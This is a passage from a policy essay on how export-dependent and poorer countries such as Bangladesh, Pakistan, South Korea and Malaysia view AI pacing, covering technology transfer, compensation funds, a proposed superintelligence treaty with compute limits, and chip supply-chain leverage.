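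Export structure is a poor predictor of what governments say about AI. Pakistan and Türkiye lean the way their exports suggest, but Singapore and the Netherlands lean the other way. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and it signed both the call for control and the Paris Declaration. Bangladesh and South Korea took no position on how fast frontier AI should advance.

Alliances explain the November vote better. Western countries and Japan opposed a Russian draft, while Mexico voted against Washington despite depending on the American market. But alliances don't explain support for control. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed the Finnish–Norwegian call belong to NATO, the US-led military alliance, although Washington had just spent months opposing the proposal in principle.

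The request for access to technology is most typical of the poorer countries. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Assembly that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Rahman said almost exactly the same for Bangladesh. Congo exports copper and cobalt while Bangladesh exports shirts, but both are poor and have very little computing power. These shared conditions seem to have shaped their speeches more than their exports did.

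Fear of exclusion explains why Pakistan and India insist on having a say and on building their own models. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including both countries, but exempted 18 close allies such as South Korea. It withdrew the rule in May 2025, but governments had seen how quickly another country could cut off their supply. Singapore also faced these limits, though, and still signed the call for control.

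These explanations overlap too much to separate cleanly. Bangladesh is poor, makes clothes, lacks chips and belongs to the Group of 77, and any one of those could account for its speech. The best test would be a country that has good access to AI but still depends on low-wage assembly, and there are hardly any.

### Why nobody mentions factory jobs

Jahangir and Hendrix quote 11 governments, and none of the quoted passages mentions factory jobs. Neither do the full texts of the Group of 77's statement, the Finnish–Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration. The 11 passages are excerpts from longer speeches, which may mention factory jobs elsewhere, but apparently not as a reason to speed up or slow down AI.

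Export economies likely have several reasons not to raise factory automation in international talks. Foreign ministries write the UN speeches, while labor and industry ministries worry about factories. A prime minister who says publicly that robots will soon replace the country's garment workers gives clothing brands a reason to place their orders elsewhere. The Group of 77 also issues joint statements with China, whose factories are automating fastest, so it could hardly use them to complain about automation.

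A government that doesn't mention its export interest in a speech may have worked it out and decided not to raise it, or may never have thought about it. Bangladesh's government had its own estimate of the garment jobs that automation could eliminate, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its silence.

### Terms that could win exporters' support

Bangladesh already gains from slower frontier AI development, so it mainly needs assurance that a slowdown won't cut it off from useful AI. South Korea and Malaysia would lose orders in a slowdown and would want something in return for agreeing to one.

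Bangladesh asked for **technology transfer**. The most useful technology for a garment exporter is whatever helps a worker sew a shirt in less time. Today's sewing robots would do little good, because they pay for themselves too slowly at Bangladeshi wages. Cheaper aids such as self-adjusting sewing machines, and AI models that factories and clinics can run themselves, would help more.

The objection to technology transfer is that companies own the technology and governments can't simply give it away. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have obliged rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries. But Suerie Moon found in 2008 that most of the programs rich countries reported didn't target those countries. Transferring the most capable models would also spread the technology that pacing is meant to control, so a pacing deal would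 have to offer older models and tools instead.

A capacity fund would pay for training, data and computing. Congo supported one in September, and the Group of 77 asked for voluntary financing. Guterres has set a target of $3 billion, about a day and a half of the $725 billion or more that American cloud companies expect to spend on AI facilities and equipment in 2026. The money is available, but a voluntary fund depends on donors who may lose interest. The fund would also only help countries adopt AI, and training Bangladeshi engineers to use it would not bring back orders lost to automated factories in Ningbo.

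Shared computing, the Bridgetown proposal, could be quite cheap. Ten thousand processors at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, plus buildings and power. That many processors would be far too few to compete at the frontier but enough to adapt existing models to local languages and uses. But an American company designs most of these chips and the US government controls their export, so the countries sharing them would still depend on American permission.

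Compensation would go to countries that lose orders. If Bangladesh's four million garment workers each earn a sewing worker's wage of about $140 a month, together they earn about $6.7 billion a year. A 1% levy on the cloud companies' AI spending would raise at least $7.3 billion, enough to replace all of those wages.

A compensation fund would have difficulty deciding when to pay. Researchers needed years to estimate how robots in the United States affected Colombia, and their later results were much milder than their first. If the fund waited for proof, it would pay long after the factories had closed. Paying by a formula, such as clothing's share of exports, would be faster but would also send money to countries that had lost nothing.

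The levy would work even less well for hardware suppliers such as South Korea and Malaysia, because pacing would cut AI spending and shrink the levy just as they lost orders. Similar promises also have a poor record. Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change, and three years later donors had pledged less than $1 billion.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose **global economic reforms**. They want international tax rules that let poorer countries collect a share of the profits that technology giants earn from their citizens, and competition rules that stop a few firms from charging monopoly prices worldwide. They also want looser intellectual property rules for developing countries and more publicly funded research that everyone can use. Unlike a capacity fund, these reforms address how income leaves a country that buys AI from abroad.

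But a tax would recover little of the lost income. In the invented economy that lost $4.3 billion by paying foreign AI suppliers $1.3 billion a year, a 10% tax on the payments would recover $130 million, about 3% of the loss, and only if the suppliers didn't pass the tax on to their customers. Countries that sell to the United States may not dare to collect it. In 2025 India scrapped a 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising revenue, and Canada dropped its digital services tax to restart trade talks with Washington.

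### How a treaty would treat everyone else

A treaty on superintelligence could include some of these terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies AI risk, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and would register and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Safe AI applications that exist today could stay in use.

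Other countries could join the coalition. Those that stayed out would find it hard to buy advanced chips and could face sanctions. If they tried to build dangerous AI, the coalition could sabotage or disable their equipment.

On paper, this is close to ideal for Bangladesh. The country would keep AI tutoring by text message and AI reading of medical images, and if the limits covered the models that control robots, better versions of those would come later. Bangladesh would also have little trouble complying.

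Dar's objection still applies fully. Companies in the United States and China would keep the models they have already trained with far more than 10^24 calculations, but a Pakistani company could never legally train an equal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly lets five countries keep their weapons, while the rest promise not to build any and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. India and Pakistan never joined it, so a similar AI treaty would have to offer them more, such as guaranteed access to existing models at fixed prices and a share in running the inspections.

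A regional computing pool would also fall under the rules. Ten thousand H100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^24 calculations in about three days. The pool would therefore need inspection, but inspecting one large pool is much easier than finding hundreds of small ones. Countries could accept inspectors in the pool in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips for it.

If the treaty imposed sanctions on non-members, losing access to advanced chips would barely hurt a country that buys almost none. Trade sanctions on its clothing would devastate it but serve little purpose, since it can't build superintelligence anyway. The treaty needs the consent of countries that make chips or host large data centers, such as South Korea, the Netherlands and Malaysia. Low-wage assemblers would add votes and legitimacy but would have little power to bargain over terms.

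### Minerals, chip assembly and Pax Silica

Some poorer countries hope that minerals will give them bargaining power. Congo and South Africa both connected AI to their minerals at the UN in September, and South Africa wants more of the processing done in Africa. China showed how strong such a position can be in 2025, when its limits on exports of rare earth magnets stopped some car production lines within weeks. But China's power comes from refining roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but Chinese companies refine most of it for use in batteries. A Congolese embargo would hurt carmakers and phone makers well before it hurt anyone training AI, and Congo would lose the export income immediately.

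Chip assembly gives countries more direct influence over AI. Malaysia tests and packages roughly an eighth of the world's chips, and a missing step can hold up a product worth far more than the step. The hypothetical Mexican plant exports $100 million of servers a year, $10 million of which stays in Mexico. If it stopped for six months, buyers would go without $50 million of servers and Mexico would lose $5 million.

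A threat to stop production at these plants works only once, because foreign companies own many of them and would then move the work to a country that had not interfered. Mexico would then lose $10 million every year. Taiwan also does most of the advanced packaging for the best AI processors, so buyers could manage without Malaysia for longer than its market share suggests.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of its suppliers that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early members, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following months. Members can expect investment and reliable customers, and a supplier that the United States needs can bargain for better terms. Forethought recommends roughly this strategy to middle powers.

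Pax Silica exists to build AI faster and to depend less on China. Members that wanted slower AI development would have to threaten the supply chain they have promised to protect, and the United States would probably respond by moving the work elsewhere. Low-wage clothing exporters have nothing to offer the group and gain little from its success. Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates belong to it and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, so they evidently think they can speed up the supply of chips while tightening control over the models that run on them. These aims are compatible as long as control means testing models, but if it came to mean training fewer large ones, chip orders would shrink.
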